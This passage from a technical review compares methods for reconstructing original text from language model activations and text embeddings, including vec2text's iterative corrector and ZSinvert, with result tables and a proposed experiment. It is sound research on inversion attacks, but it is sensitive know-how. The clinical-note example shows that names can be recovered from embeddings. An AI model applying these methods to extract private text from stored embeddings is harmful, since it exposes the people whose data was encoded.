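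$$0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 280 = 30.7$$

This is about 31 tries instead of 270. The table shows how the average changes with the decoder's success rate.

| Right token among the proposals (%) | Average tries per token | Compared with 270 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 280 | 4 per cent more |
| 30 | 197 | 27 per cent fewer |
| 90 | 31 | 9 times fewer |
| 99 | 5.8 | 47 times fewer |

In general, let a be the share of positions where the proposals succeed, m the number of proposals, k the average number of tries when they succeed, and n the average for the plain search. Proposals reduce the number of tries if

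$$a > \frac{m}{n + m - k}$$

With the numbers above, a has to exceed 3.6 per cent. On Mistral-7B, where SIPIT needs about 60 tries, a has to exceed 15 per cent. The calculation leaves out the compute needed to run the decoder. It also assumes that the tokens the decoder misses are as hard for the search as the average token, but they may be harder or easier.

A language model can also help an evolutionary search such as EPO. In tests by Graham and colleagues, EPO found texts with higher activations when a language model periodically rewrote its prompts. The targets in these tests were single directions, so the results show that rewriting helps a search find strongly activating text, but not whether it helps recover an original text.

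### A second model that corrects the guess

Vec2text (Morris et al., 2023) is the best-studied combination, although it inverts text embeddings rather than language model activations. A decoder writes a first guess. A second model, the corrector, then takes the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two, and the guess itself, and writes a new text. This step repeats with each new text as the next guess. The corrector was trained on the decoder's guesses, each paired with the true text.

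One example is a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass. The first guess had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the target and gave the wrong birth date and birthplace. The second reached 0.99 and had the right year, but the day and town were still wrong. The third differed from the original only by a comma, and the fourth was exact.

The table shows how the results depend on the number of correction steps. The first two result columns are for 32-token Wikipedia passages and the open GTR-base encoder. The other two are for an OpenAI encoder and web passages, which average 32 tokens in one column and 81 in the other.

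| Correction steps | GTR-base, BLEU | GTR-base, exact (%) | OpenAI, 32 tokens, exact (%) | OpenAI, 81 tokens, exact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50.7 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 83.9 | 40.2 | 15.0 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 85.4 | 40.6 | 14.8 | 3.4 |
| 50, keeping several texts | 97.3 | 92.0 | 60.9 | 8.0 |

Going from 20 to 50 steps adds almost nothing if the system keeps one text at a time. Keeping several texts helps much more. The corrector writes several new versions of each text, and the system keeps those whose embeddings lie closest to the target. With eight texts, this takes up to 64 encoder runs per step, or up to 3,200 over 50 steps. At a length of 81 tokens, this version still recovers only 8 per cent of texts exactly.

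Morris and colleagues drew many texts from the uncorrected decoder and picked the one closest to the target. This worked far less well, recovering at most 1 per cent of texts exactly, presumably because the right text was rarely among those drawn.

A further experiment shows that the corrector relies heavily on feedback from the encoder. A corrector that never saw the embedding of its latest guess recovered 4.2 per cent of texts after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0 per cent for the normal one. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) calls a model semi-amortized if it can use the objective while it works out a solution. The normal corrector fits this definition because the encoder's output shows how far each guess is from the target, whereas the corrector without this feedback can only edit text.

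In the other experiment, Morris and colleagues changed the starting text and ran 20 steps.

| Starting text | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| Decoder's guess | 51.6 |
| Random tokens | 50.0 |
| The word "the", 32 times | 49.8 |
| An unrelated sentence about a motorcycle | 52.0 |

The decoder's guess gave no measurable advantage. The corrector receives the target embedding at every step, so it can discard a useless starting text and in effect decode from scratch. The guess may save a step or two early on, which a comparison after 20 steps wouldn't show. Vec2text's results are evidence for repeated correction with feedback, but they provide little evidence about whether a decoder's guess helps a search that has no trained corrector.

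The improvement matters most for details such as names. On clinical notes with invented names, correction raised the share of full names recovered from 10.8 to 89.2 per cent, although the corrected system reproduced only 26 per cent of the notes exactly.

A corrector takes a lot of compute to train. For the three encoders that Elaasar and Lopes attacked, training the decoder took 4 to 15 hours on five GPUs and training the corrector took 28 to 48. In total, the decoders took about 161 GPU-hours and the correctors about 612. For the OpenAI encoder, the stored first guesses alone took up 192 gigabytes. They ran at most five correction steps and didn't test the decoder without the corrector, so their scores don't show how much the corrector helped.

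Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, avoid training a decoder for each encoder. Their method, ZSinvert, runs in rounds:

1. A language model receives a generic instruction to tell a story. At each position it proposes 30 next tokens for each of 30 partial texts, and the search keeps the 30 extended texts whose embeddings lie closest to the target.
2. The search runs again, this time with an instruction to write a sentence similar to the best text so far.
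3. A correction model reads the texts found up to now and predicts the original. Its output goes into the instruction for the next round, which repeats steps 2 and 3.

The correction model does not take the target embedding as input, so the same model can be used with every encoder. Zhang and colleagues trained it in ten minutes on inversions of 400 documents embedded by a single encoder, Contriever. The table shows its effect on 32-token web passages, with cosine similarity on a scale of 0 to 100.

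| Encoder | F1 before correction | F1 after | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR | 31.8 | 54.4 | 93.7 | 87.4 |
| GTE-Qwen | 23.0 | 50.4 | 90.3 | 80.8 |
| GTE | 38.1 | 52.9 | 97.2 | 94.4 |
| Contriever | 59.0 | 59.5 | 89.7 | 81.4 |

In every row, correction raises the word overlap and lowers the cosine similarity to the target. The search had found texts that fit the embedding well but used the wrong words, and the correction model rewrote them as more likely English. An analyst who kept whichever text had the higher cosine similarity would often discard the better reconstruction. This is a particular risk with embeddings because no proof guarantees that only one text fits closely.

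ZSinvert recovers the subject of a text more reliably than its wording. Its reconstruction of a passage about paying around $450 to remove a 45-foot tree kept both numbers but worded the sentence differently. Its F1 for GTR was 54, below the 67 that vec2text's decoder reached before any correction, though on different passages. ZSinvert tolerates noise better. Its F1 stayed at about 50 to 60 when noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 was added to each entry of the embeddings. The same noise cut vec2text's BLEU to 13 per cent of its value on clean embeddings.

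Zhang and colleagues describe ZSinvert as needing many fewer encoder queries than vec2text, which is true only for a small number of targets. Vec2text had to embed five million training passages. For a 32-token text, ZSinvert embeds about 28,000 partial texts per round, or about 250,000 over the nine rounds they use, so it reaches five million queries after about 20 documents. It also took 90 seconds per document on one GPU.

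Further training can also adapt a decoder to a single target. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) describes sequential methods, which retrain a network on simulated data close to the case at hand. For inversion, an analyst could write variations on the decoder's guess, record the language model's activations for them, and train the decoder briefly on these examples before decoding again. Each target would need its own short training run, so this would suit a few important activations better than a large collection.

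### When combining does not help

If a plain token-by-token search already recovers every prompt, as SIPIT did in tests by Nikolaou and colleagues, a decoder's guess can make the search faster but not more accurate. On a small model, where the search takes a few seconds, the total time saved may never exceed the time spent training the decoder.

A decoder can be confidently wrong, as when Zhao and colleagues' decoder produced text about Mark Jones instead of Rob James. Its other proposals for the name may also be wrong, and drawing more samples may not help. With a full state sequence, the test rejects each wrong name, so the mistake only adds a few tries. With a single state, the search can't identify which part of the text is wrong, and starting from a fluent text about the wrong person may lead to another such text.

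Wrong proposals do more damage when the states are noisy, because the search has to accept the nearest candidate instead of continuing until one fits. If the right token isn't among the proposals, the search takes the best wrong one without warning. The proposals therefore affect accuracy as well as speed, and proposals from a language model bias the result towards ordinary phrasing.

One extra token in the guess shifts every later token. Suppose the prompt begins "Patient seen on 3 May" and the decoder writes "The patient seen on 3 May". From the second position on, each decoded token is one place too late. A correct word in the wrong place produces the wrong state, so the repair procedure would search for every remaining token even though the decoder recovered nearly all of them. To realign the texts, the analyst can repair one or two tokens, look for them nearby in the decoded text, and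 continue from there. Checking a few possible alignments takes one short run of the model each, far less computation than one search.

Token positions can shift even when the decoder gets the words right. T5 and Llama split text into tokens differently, so a T5 decoder's output has to be retokenized for Llama, and a missing space or capital letter can change the number of tokens. If the decoder leaves out a whole sentence, as Dong and colleagues' sometimes did, the search has to recover that sentence token by token before the rest of the guess lines up with the original.

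### The experiment that is missing

A short literature search found no published test that uses a trained text decoder to supply the starting point or the candidates for a search on hidden states. Such a test could use one layer of one model, such as layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, with saved states from 500 new prompts at each length of 16, 64 and 256 tokens. Half of the prompts should resemble the decoder's training texts and half should be code, because the benefit of using the decoder depends on how often it is right.

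The conditions should separate the value of the guess from the value of the prior and of the extra computation:

| Condition | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Search from its usual start | Baseline |
| Search from the decoder's text | The value of the guess |
| Search from the decoder's text for a different prompt | Whether any fluent text works as well |
| Search from the true text with one token changed | How much a nearly perfect guess could help |
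| Token tests with a language model's proposals first | The value of a prior |
| Token tests with the decoder's proposals first | What reading the activation adds to the prior |

Token tests that can fall back on the whole vocabulary always find the right text when given exact full state sequences, so a comparison of proposers should count token passes per prompt, including those for the decoder and the language model. It should report the slowest tenth of prompts as well as the average. Searches that start from a whole text can fail, so they should be compared by exact match at several fixed budgets. Repeating the token tests with noisy states would show whether proposals reduce accuracy.

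If the search works as well starting from the decoder's text for a different prompt as from its text for the right one, the starting text doesn't matter, as with vec2text's corrector. If a language model's proposals save as many passes as the decoder's, there is no need to train a decoder for this purpose.

Recovering text from a single state needs a separate run, because the search can't test one token at a time or use intermediate states. The decoder's guess can help most in this case. The run should use the same starting conditions and add a corrector that reads the target state, the state of the current guess and the difference between them. The uncorrected decoder should get the same number of re-encoded samples as the corrector, so that any gain from the corrector can't be due to more attempts.
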